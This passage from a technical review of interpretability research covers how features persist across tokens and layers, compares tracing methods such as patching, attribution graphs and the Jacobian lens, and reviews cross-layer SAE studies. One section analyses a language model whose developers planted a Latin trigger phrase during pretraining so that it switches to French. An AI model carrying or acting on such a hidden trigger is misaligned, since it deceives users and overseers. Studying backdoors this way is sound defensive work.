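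This could also distort what an SAE shows. The sparsity penalty charges for a region's feature again at every token. Take a single feature with true strength $s$ whose direction doesn't overlap with any other. Minimizing

$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z \quad \text{with } z \ge 0$$

gives $z = s - \lambda/2$ when $s$ is above $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 2$, true strengths of 1.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 at four successive tokens become activations of 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0. The feature appears to switch on and off, although the property holds throughout.

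nostalgebraist calls this "spurious localization" and suggests that it explains a common puzzle. The texts that activate an SAE feature most strongly often share an obvious property, but the pattern of activation within each text seems arbitrary. Later researchers built temporal SAEs, which encourage some features to stay steady from token to token, on the same view of language.

However, the argument shows only that a model needs certain information at many positions, not that one direction stays active at all of them. In a French document, the lower layers could infer the language again at each token, or attention heads could fetch it from the first few words when needed. Context also matters more for a word like *table*, which is spelled the same in English, than for *maison*, which identifies the language by itself.

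nostalgebraist makes a related point about ambiguity. Before the last attention layer, the same vector can mean different things in two different texts, because later layers can use attention to settle which meaning applies. A property can therefore hold across a whole region without every residual stream in it stating the property explicitly.

### What training rewards

Errors at later tokens also train the computation at earlier ones, so a model could learn to compute something at token 5 that helps only at token 50. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. It also offers an alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, in which the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

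Myopic training separates the two by blocking gradients from the error at one position to the hidden states at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use those earlier hidden states, but training does not reward it for making them useful to later positions.

The first experiment used a toy task in which preparing for later positions is useful. Each position receives a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$, the correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is $x_n$. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ doesn't help at position $n$ but saves work at later positions. With $p = 0.3$, a two-layer model reached an error of 0.003 after normal training and 1.03 after myopic training. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

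Linear probes showed that after the first layer of the normally trained model, each position held the sine of its own number but not the sines of earlier numbers. The earlier sines appeared only after the second layer, once attention had gathered them for the output. So the model prepared a feature for later tokens, but the feature stayed at its own position until attention gathered it for a later token.

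Wu and colleagues trained models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on 64-token sequences of ordinary text. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model got about 94% of the reduction in loss that context gave the normal model, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss between myopic and normal training grew with model size, so pre-caching may matter more in large models.

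### Features that do not help with the next token

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token doesn't compute it. Trained models contain many such features. Rofin et al. investigate which part of the training signal produced each one.

Choose one residual stream vector, $x_{l,t}$. Let $L_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\tilde{L}_j$ be the same error with gradients blocked at $x_{l,t}$. The full training gradient is then the sum of three parts:

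$$\text{direct} = \nabla L_t - \nabla \tilde{L}_t$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j > t} \big( \nabla L_j - \nabla \tilde{L}_j \big)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla \tilde{L}_j$$

The direct part comes from paths that run through the chosen vector to the prediction of the next token. The pre-cached part comes from paths that run through the same vector and then through attention to later predictions. The shared part comes from all paths that avoid the vector. It can still affect which features appear in the vector because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns to compute where it is useful can also appear where it isn't.

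To measure these influences, Rofin and colleagues trained a model and fitted a linear probe for each feature. They then retrained the model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. At every step they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the feature's strength towards its final value, and added up the results. They also trained models with some paths removed. Myopic training blocked pre-caching, and using separate weights for early and late positions blocked sharing.

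In one toy task, the model had to find which token most often followed the letter A in a random sequence. This takes two attention steps, much as an induction head does. Accuracy was 99–100% with normal gradients but 76% with myopic training, because at first nothing rewards the earlier step of marking the tokens that follow an A.

In the main test, Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello and probed it for the contents of each square. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its piece would change the set of legal next moves. The probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each gradient path, where a positive number means the path helped the feature develop.

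| Gradient path | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the influences from pre-caching and shared weights were positive. Most of the support seems to have come from shared weights. These results come from a single training run and 16 central squares, and the influences varied considerably during a game.

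Rofin and colleagues then trained four-layer language models on 64-token extracts from simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. They probed both kinds of model for 20 common grammatical tags and for the token's position in the original story, measured from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Despite the higher loss, probes for nearly all these features worked about as well in the myopic models as in the normal ones. Direct influence was larger than pre-cached influence at every layer for the grammatical tags, but pre-cached influence was larger in the two middle layers for story position.

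This fits the language argument fairly well, since grammar changes quickly and story position changes very slowly. But story position was the only slow feature in the test, so the difference could have some other cause.

The gap of 0.76 between normal and myopic training is also much larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found in a bigger model, which seems at odds with the idea that the gap grows with model size. The studies used different texts, training lengths and methods of blocking gradients. Wu and colleagues let the error at a later token train the key and value matrices applied to earlier streams. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the keys and values, which also prevents this training. Some of the 0.76 gap may therefore reflect poorly trained attention rather than a lack of preparation for later tokens.

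Retraining a large model twice takes too much compute, so researchers used a substitute for retraining with Gemma 2 2B. They set individual SAE features from layer 15 to zero at a token where each was highly active, then divided the change in later predictions by the change in the next-token prediction. Among 14,565 features, this ratio ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features at both extremes were more likely than others to concern code, mathematics or text structure.

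The ratio is a weak measure of how long a feature persists across tokens. A high ratio shows that later predictions depended on that one token, but attention heads could have copied the feature to every token in between or fetched it only once. A feature that the lower layers recompute at each token would have a low ratio however long it stayed active, because the deletion would leave the later copies intact.

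Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single residual stream. These maps relied more on features with low ratios than on those with high ratios. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, at least as an explanation of why a model's current state contains some information about later words.

They fitted a separate probe for each layer and position, so their results don't establish whether one direction persists. A square's contents could be readable along one direction at move 20 and a different one at move 24. And the incentives may be different in newer models. DeepSeek-V4, for instance, is also trained to predict tokens beyond the next one, so a feature that doesn't help predict the next token can still receive a fairly direct training signal.

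### What each argument predicts

| Argument | What we should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | At a single token position, a feature keeps roughly its original strength at higher layers, while its share of the normalized input falls | Later layers regularly write against it |
| Language | Information about topic, style and speaker is available at most positions and changes slowly, while part of speech changes quickly | Slow properties are readable at only a few positions, even when later predictions depend on them |
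| Training | Features appear before they are useful, at positions that later tokens read, but less clearly than features that help at once | Models represent only what helps with the next token |

None of these predictions requires the same direction to stay elevated across consecutive positions. Such persistence is most plausible when a property matters at nearly every token and the shared weights can detect it from nearby words, as with a document's language. It is least plausible for a detail such as a contract's closing date, which few later tokens need.

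## Methods for tracing information through layers and positions

Testing these predictions requires determining whether a feature is present in a residual stream, whether the model uses it there, and what route it took to get there. Few methods can determine more than one of these.

After the prompt "The dogs in the park", the next word could be "are" but not "is", because "dogs" is plural. The model has to predict that word at "park", three positions after "dogs", so attention must carry information about "dogs" to "park", either directly or through the positions between them.

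### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

The simplest method follows from the unrolled sum. If $c$ is the output of one head or MLP at "park", its direct contribution to the model's preference for "are" over "is" is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

where $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding matrix and $\sigma$ is the divisor that the final normalization used on this prompt. Direct logit attribution takes one run of the model and gives every component a signed score.

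The score covers only the component's direct path to the output. An MLP that marks "dogs" as plural writes at the position of "dogs", so it has no score at "park", even if every later step depends on it.

Cancellation causes the opposite error. Suppose an MLP in layer 2 writes a vector that scores +3, and a head in layer 10 reads that vector and writes its negative, which scores −3. Both components look important. But removing the MLP's output would also remove the head's, so the net direct effect on the prediction would be zero. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes heads and MLPs that delete earlier outputs in this way.

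Researchers can also multiply an SAE feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives each vocabulary token a score. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted the features whose highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group, such as variants of one word. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers qualified, but more than half did in the last layer. They checked the scores by deleting qualifying features on real prompts. In 88–100% of pairs, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than deleting a comparison feature of the same size did. The projection is therefore informative mainly for late features.

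The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(x_{l,t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_{l,t})\big)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, tried this on a Gemma model with 34 layers and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers it examined, the top tokens included "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

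The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a word along the direction that the unembedding reads. This is reasonable in the later layers, but in earlier layers the readout is often gibberish, even though the residual stream may still contain information. A clear readout shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, if the readout shows "spider" and the model answers "eight", the model could have produced that answer without using the "spider" direction.

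### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information. It needs two prompts that lead to different outputs, here "The dogs in the park" and "The dog in the park", and a number $M$ that measures the difference, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

1. Run the model on the plural prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the singular prompt.
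3. Run it on the singular prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one.

The output is a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{singular}}}{M_{\text{plural}} - M_{\text{singular}}}$$

If $M$ is +2 on the plural prompt, −2 on the singular one and +1 after the patch, recovery is 75%.

Repeating this patch on the residual stream at every layer and position shows where it affects the prediction. At layer 0, the prompts differ only at the noun, so patching "dogs" recovers the full effect. After the last attention layer, only the stream at "park" can still affect the prediction. The effect shifts from "dogs" to "park" somewhere in between, which shows where attention moves the information.

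The experiment also works in reverse, by placing an activation from the singular run in the plural run. This tests whether the activation is necessary, while the original version tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. The results can differ if a second head compensates when the first is disrupted.

A high recovery score shows that an activation contains information the model uses, but it doesn't identify that information. Patching a whole residual stream transfers every difference between the two runs. If the prompts were "The dogs in the park" and "The cat in the park", the patch would carry the species as well as the grammatical number.

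Path patching narrows the test to one connection. Suppose the first MLP writes $m$ at the noun on the singular prompt and $m'$ on the plural one. To test its direct effect on a later component, the experimenter changes only what that component reads:

$$x_{\text{read}} = x + (m' - m)$$

The components in between keep their original outputs. The later component then computes a new output, which feeds into the prediction. If the later component is an attention head at "park", the experimenter can change just the noun's value to test what the head copies, or just its key to test whether the head attends to the noun.

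The number of paths grows quickly with depth, so researchers often estimate effects from gradients. For a small change from $a$ to $a'$, the effect on the output is roughly

$$(a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

which needs only a few runs for the whole network. The estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. Another problem is that many automatic searches treat a component as equally relevant at all positions, as *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out. Such a search might identify the right head without showing that it moves information from "dogs" to "park". The paper extends edge attribution patching, a gradient method that scores connections, to treat positions separately.

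### Information-flow graphs

An information-flow graph covers all positions at once without interventions. Its nodes are the residual stream vectors at each layer and position. Its edges are the residual connections and the terms $A_{t,s} W_O W_V \bar{x}_s$ that each head adds at position $t$.

Information flow routes, which Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita proposed in 2024, score the vector $z$ that an edge carries by how close it lies to the updated stream $y$:

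$$\mathrm{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

Each edge's share is its score divided by the sum of these scores. The procedure starts at the final position in the top layer and works downward, keeping the edges whose share exceeds a chosen threshold.

This method is better than plotting attention weights because an attention sink with a tiny value vector gets almost no share. But the scores have no sign, so they can hide cancellation. Suppose the residual stream has the value 6 along one axis and a head adds −2, leaving 4. The residual connection scores $4 - |4 - 6| = 2$. The head scores $4 - |4 + 2| = -2$, which the formula sets to zero. The head therefore disappears from the graph, although it removed a third of the value.

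Each edge also measures its share of the next vector, not its effect on the answer. A thick edge from "dogs" to "park" might mostly carry the topic of animals and contribute little to the choice of verb. Because the graph follows only the values that heads copy, it does not show why the heads attended to those positions.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace named features instead of whole vectors. They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the vector it received. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

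$$f_k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{k}\, x_k\big), \qquad \hat{m}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to l} f_k$$

Here $f_k$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$, $\hat{m}_l$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $l$, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero.

For a given prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original model, then hold its attention weights and normalization divisors fixed.
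2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term that makes up the difference.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove nodes and edges that matter little for the output.

With the attention weights and divisors fixed, one feature's effect on another's input is linear. The edge from a source $i$ to a target $j$ is the source's activation times a weight:

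$$E_{i \to j} = f_i\, w_{i \to j}$$

An edge's weight is the sum over all paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector through residual connections and OV maps. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. With the default settings, step 4 cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the last three words of the name. On each path, features for the word contributed to features for saying its first letter in the right place, which contributed to a "say DAG" feature.

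The transcoder only approximates the model. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced that model's most likely token on 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest predictions. Adding error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but no edges lead into an error node, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Matching the outputs also doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is the same, so Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

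If the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7 each write the same feature, a cross-layer transcoder can represent all three writes with a single feature at layer 5. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides whether the first write persisted or later layers kept renewing it.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend.

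*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which is correct but leaves out how the model found that token. This omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question, where the model's main task is to choose which option to attend to.

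Their solution uses the fact that an attention score, before softmax, is a product of two residual streams. If SAEs write each normalized stream as a sum of features with activations $f$ and directions $d$, the score splits into pairs:

$$q_t \cdot k_s \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_j$$

The full expression also has terms for biases and for whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. On the Sally prompt, one important feature in the keys represented the name of an aunt or uncle. Reducing it only in the keys of selected heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

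Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head makes up for it. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. This backup also complicates patching, because a head can contribute to the result even if removing it alone changes little.

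Their extension also calculates how much each head contributes to an edge. To avoid chains of heads, it uses SAEs at every layer and connects only neighbouring layers, so edges through MLPs are no longer linear. The score for one position only partly explains the attention it receives, because softmax also takes into account the scores of the other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because the other positions had low scores.

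Even a single head may be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary experiments with a transcoder for attention layers. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that models spread a single attention feature over several heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space of queries and keys into small interpretable parts to study why heads attend where they do.

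### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, improve on the logit lens by estimating what the remaining layers do to a vector. For each layer they compute

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right]$$

where $x_{L,t'}$ is the final residual stream at position $t'$. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that describes how each entry of the final state responds to a small change in each entry of the earlier one. The average runs over many prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. The lens inserts this matrix into the earlier formula:

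$$\mathrm{Jlens}(x_{l,t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l\, x_{l,t})\big)$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

The average includes later positions because attention can read the stream at $t$ when the model predicts later words. In our example, the word after "dogs" is "in", which would also follow "dog", so the plural matters only for the verb, which the model predicts at "park". An average restricted to $t' = t$ would leave out this kind of effect. Gurnee and colleagues include both the current position and later ones because they want to find the words that a vector makes the model more likely to say at any point from $t$ onward. Averaging over unrelated prompts also helps find these words, because it keeps general tendencies and removes effects specific to one text.

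Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence has 8,256 pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$, and $t'$ is later than $t$ in 8,128 of them. However, the effect per pair should be much larger when $t' = t$, because the residual connection contributes only to those pairs. They also tried averaging over $t' = t$ alone, averaging over later positions alone, and freezing the attention patterns, and the results were fairly consistent.

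The average mixes effects one token later with effects 100 tokens later, so the lens can't reveal how long a feature lasts.

On the spider prompt, the Jacobian lens revealed the animal at an earlier layer than the logit lens did. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question with the answer "red" and the intermediate step "Mars". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the logit lens gave meaningless fragments in the lower 58% of the network. They also tested the tuned lens, which trains a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. It gave "red" from 38% of the network's depth, and "Mars" was mostly absent from its output.

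The readout alone does not prove that the model uses a concept on a particular prompt. To test this, researchers swap the vector's coordinates along two lens directions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. *J-Space* reports that in a larger set of these tests, swaps at ordinary strength produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials.

Gurnee and colleagues also use the lens to follow concepts that a model is instructed to hold in mind. But the lens has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it works poorly for concepts that take several tokens to express. Its readouts are also mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it may miss information that the model uses but is not disposed to put into words.

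### From a plural noun to a plural verb

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) combines several of these methods to trace number agreement through Pythia-70M, a model with only six layers. Its prompts come in pairs, such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park", or "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees".

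Researchers measured the model's preference for singular verbs across 367 verb pairs. A single pair would be misleading, because a feature that favours "has" over "is", for example, may concern tense rather than number. They then trained SAEs on the output of each attention and MLP sublayer to show which sublayer wrote a feature. An SAE on the residual stream would have mixed together everything written up to that point.

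Next they looked for features whose activations hardly overlapped between singular and plural prompts, and used gradients to pick those likely to affect the verb. For each candidate, they took a plural prompt and gave the feature the value it had on the matching singular prompt. If a later feature normally has the value $F_{\text{pl}}$ on the plural prompt and $F_{\text{sg}}$ on the singular one, the strength of the connection is

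$$\text{strength} = \frac{F_{\text{pl}} - F_{\text{patched}}}{F_{\text{pl}} - F_{\text{sg}}}$$

In Pythia, the first MLP writes one plural feature. This MLP reads only the noun, because attention and the MLP run in parallel. The last attention layer writes another feature at the final token, which promotes plural verbs. Patching the first feature at the noun removed 75% of the singular–plural difference in the second, and a single head in the last attention layer carried more than half of the effect.

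To separate direct links from indirect ones, Solinsky and Pakhomov patched the early feature again while holding the features in between at their normal values, following the same logic as path patching. They removed a link from the diagram if its strength fell below 0.2.

The resulting diagrams contain two routes for sentences in which other words separate the subject from its verb. The shorter one carries information directly from the noun to the final token. The longer one carries it first to the token right after the noun, such as "that", and then to the final token. The longer route includes a double negative, in which a layer 2 feature that is high after singular nouns suppresses a plural-verb feature in layer 4. A plural noun lowers the layer 2 feature, which lets the plural-verb feature rise. This is inhibition in the sense that raising one feature lowers another, and it doesn't show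 that any component writes against a direction already in the residual stream.

At the end of both routes, plural information mainly suppresses a default preference for singular verbs. Most of the grammatical-number features the study found mark plural nouns, and hardly any mark singular ones. The same was true of the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a plural feature usually changed the verb more than adding one did in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama.

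The layer-4 feature also persists across tokens. In longer sentences such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", it is elevated throughout the clause after "birds", although the verb for "birds" comes only after the clause. The feature can evidently stay elevated even where it makes the prediction worse. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular, but the feature pushes the model towards a plural verb. Removing it at the final token made the model favour singular verbs more strongly.

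The study also shows that each method can easily mislead on its own. One feature in the layer-4 MLP strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers set it to a high value at the end of sentences like "The men that the dog sees". But its normal value depended on the noun inside the clause ("dog"), so the model does not use it to make the verb agree with "men". Intervening on a feature shows what it can do, so researchers also need to measure its normal values to check whether the model uses it that way.

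The gradient search also missed features. For one sentence type, it found only one of three plural features in the first MLP, although full patching showed that the other two also worked. In the larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every embedding feature instead.

The researchers could not explain why the head attends to the noun. They trained an SAE on the queries and keys, then removed its features from the query one at a time. About 11.0% of these deletions weakened the attention link by more than half, compared with 11.6% of deletions along random directions. Their account therefore explains what information the head moves more fully than why it attends to the noun, a limitation shared by attribution graphs with frozen attention.

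### A hidden phrase that switches the language

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied patching to Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. During pretraining, its developers had planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model continue English text in French. The researchers replaced the phrase's embeddings with random noise, restored one activation at a time, and measured how far the logits moved back towards French words.

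Restoring the residual stream at the last token showed that the signal arrives there in layers 3 to 7. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. No MLP in layers 8 to 30 made a positive contribution. The MLP in the last layer then turned the signal into French, with a recovery of 62%.

Replacing the stream at the last token with its corrupted version removed the switch at every layer tested. Near the top of the network, this result is almost guaranteed because that stream determines the next word. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later heads could have reread the phrase from the other eight tokens. From layer 28 on, corrupting those eight tokens had little effect.

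In most of the middle and late layers, linear probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the residual stream as English, even though it contained the signal for French. A probe's failure to detect information is therefore weak evidence that the information has faded. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is at right angles to the usual French–English direction. But that direction is poorly defined from layer 16 to 29, so it is safer to conclude only that the probes miss the signal.

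Patching scores also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Random noise made the model produce broken text in 6 of 10 examined cases. Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words instead of noise. Recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, while the results at layers 7, 15 and 31 changed by at most about three percentage points.

With noise, many middle MLPs had recovery scores between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative scores to placing an output from the clean run among corrupted activations that do not match it. So although these scores look like suppression of French, a negative patching score is not enough to establish cancellation.

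### What each method can establish

Researchers measure how long a feature lasts by fitting transport operators, which map features from one layer to another, or by correlating the feature's values between tokens at different distances in the text. None of the methods above measures this directly. The table lists what each tracing method can show when it works as intended.

| Method | Presence | Causal use | Route |
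|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | In a component's output at the predicting position | Direct effect on the output only | Final step only |
| Logit lens | For words the unembedding can read at that layer | No | No |
| Activation patching | That the activation contains some relevant difference | Yes, for the prompts tested | Which layers and positions matter, but not how they connect |
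| Path patching | That the sender's output contains some relevant difference | Yes, for the connection tested | Yes, one connection at a time |
| Information-flow graph | No | No | Approximate, without negative contributions or reasons for attention |
| Attribution graph | For features in the transcoder | Predicted, and needs an intervention to confirm | Yes, with attention patterns taken as given |
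| Jacobian lens | For concepts with a single-token name | Average effect, and needs an intervention on the prompt at hand | No |

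## Whether features survive from layer to layer

The architectural argument predicts that features carry over from layer to layer, but ordinary SAEs make this hard to check. Researchers usually train a separate one for each layer, so feature 500 at layer 6 has no particular connection to feature 500 at layer 7.

### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues avoided this problem by training a single SAE on the residual streams from all layers. Each layer's vector at each token is a separate training example, so the same dictionary entry can be active at layer 3, layer 9 or both. They expected entries to become active at some layer and remain active in later layers.

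To test this, they turned each entry's activations $h_j$ at one token into a distribution over layers:

$$P(L = l \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{l,t})}{\sum_{l'} h_j(x_{l',t})}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the entry is active at only one layer. Suppose an entry is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. The variance is zero for each token, but 9 when the two are pooled. If the entry were equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 on both tokens, the single-token and pooled variances would both be 4. The ratio of single-token to pooled variance is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

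In the models tested, mostly from the Pythia family, the ratio was about 1–10%. An entry was often active at only one layer for a given token, but that layer varied between tokens. Larger models had more entries active at several layers, and their residual streams changed less between neighbouring layers.

Some of this may come from the SAE rather than the model. The SAE rescales every vector to the same variance and keeps only the 32 largest activations. A feature that keeps its strength while the residual stream grows becomes smaller after rescaling and can drop out of the top 32 even though nothing has removed it.

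### Matching the dictionaries of different layers

Other researchers keep a separate SAE for each layer and look for corresponding features across layers. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired the features of two layers one to one by minimizing the squared distance between their SAE weights, which requires no text. They then asked a language model whether written descriptions of the paired features had the same meaning.

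In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, features from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed similar to their partners for about five layers, though the similarity fell gradually. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SAEs, because the number of active features per token varies widely in the early layers, from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4.

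They also skipped one layer at a time, converting the previous layer's features into their partners and rebuilding the residual stream from the partners. From layer 10 onward, this did little harm to the model's predictions.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) overstates this earlier work by summarizing it as showing that most residual stream features stay relatively unchanged across layers. That summary doesn't account for the failures before layer 10 or the gradual decline after it.

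One method starts from an active feature and finds the closest decoder direction in each of the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. It then checks which of these predecessors are active on the same token. In Gemma 2 2B, the origins of features were often unclear up to about layer 5. From layer 16 on, a growing share had an active predecessor only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP. Removing the closest predecessor switched off the later feature more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest, so the matches reflect some causal connection.

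Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared activations instead of weights. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and correlated every feature with every feature in the next layer. One chain of features related to panic ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 at each step. But when they counted a feature as passed through only if the correlation was at least 0.95, more than half the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

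That threshold is strict. If an on/off feature is active on 1% of tokens, and its successor is active on 90% of those tokens and no others, their correlation is 0.948 and the first feature counts as having disappeared.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the missing features were still in the stream but absent from the next SAE's dictionary. If so, the features should appear in the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The researchers found no sign of this, and suggest that the features may have split or merged. For example, a layer 2 feature for the word "evidence" in several contexts was related to a more specialized layer 4 feature for evidence in court.

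### How both results can hold

These studies use different definitions of survival:

| Study | What counts as the same feature at another layer | Compares activity on the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Lawson and colleagues | The same dictionary entry | Yes |
| Balagansky and colleagues | A partner with similar SAE weights | No |
| Laptev and colleagues | The closest decoder direction, if active | Yes |
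| Balcells and colleagues | A feature whose activations correlate at 0.95 or more | Yes |

If a direction rotates gradually, a similarity test can match it between neighbouring layers but miss it between distant ones. If it turns by 10 degrees per layer in the same plane, its cosine similarity with the original is 0.98 after one layer, 0.64 after five and 0.17 after eight. Matching features between each pair of neighbouring layers can still track it, while a multi-layer SAE may need several dictionary entries to represent it.

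A concept's measured direction rotates across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models, taking each concept's direction to be the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of texts. The mean cosine similarity between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer agreed far better, so noise does not explain the change.

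However, the original vector may still be present after this rotation. If later layers add a vector 3.4 times as long at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the original and the sum is also about 0.285. A linear probe along the original vector's direction would still detect it.

The amount of change also depends on the feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that represent one fixed token with features that respond to several unrelated things. From layer 0 to layer 1, the similarity of the single-token features was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, versus 4.0 for the others. A token's identity doesn't depend on context, which may explain why the directions of single-token features change less.

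If the whole stream rotated together, one linear map per layer could undo the rotation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a report by Oskin that the stream rotates almost as a rigid body. Lawson and colleagues tested a related idea with tuned lenses, which they used to translate each layer into the final layer's coordinates before applying their SAE. Activity on a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. A shared rotation is therefore probably not the full explanation, although tuned lenses may not align directions that don't affect the final prediction.

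Some of the remaining disagreement comes from averaging over many tokens. Two layers can have nearly identical dictionary entries but use them on different tokens, and comparing weights can't detect this. Such a mismatch cannot explain the panic features, because their activations rose and fell together on the same tokens. Those features passed from layer to layer, at least for the first six.

### Activation Transport Operators

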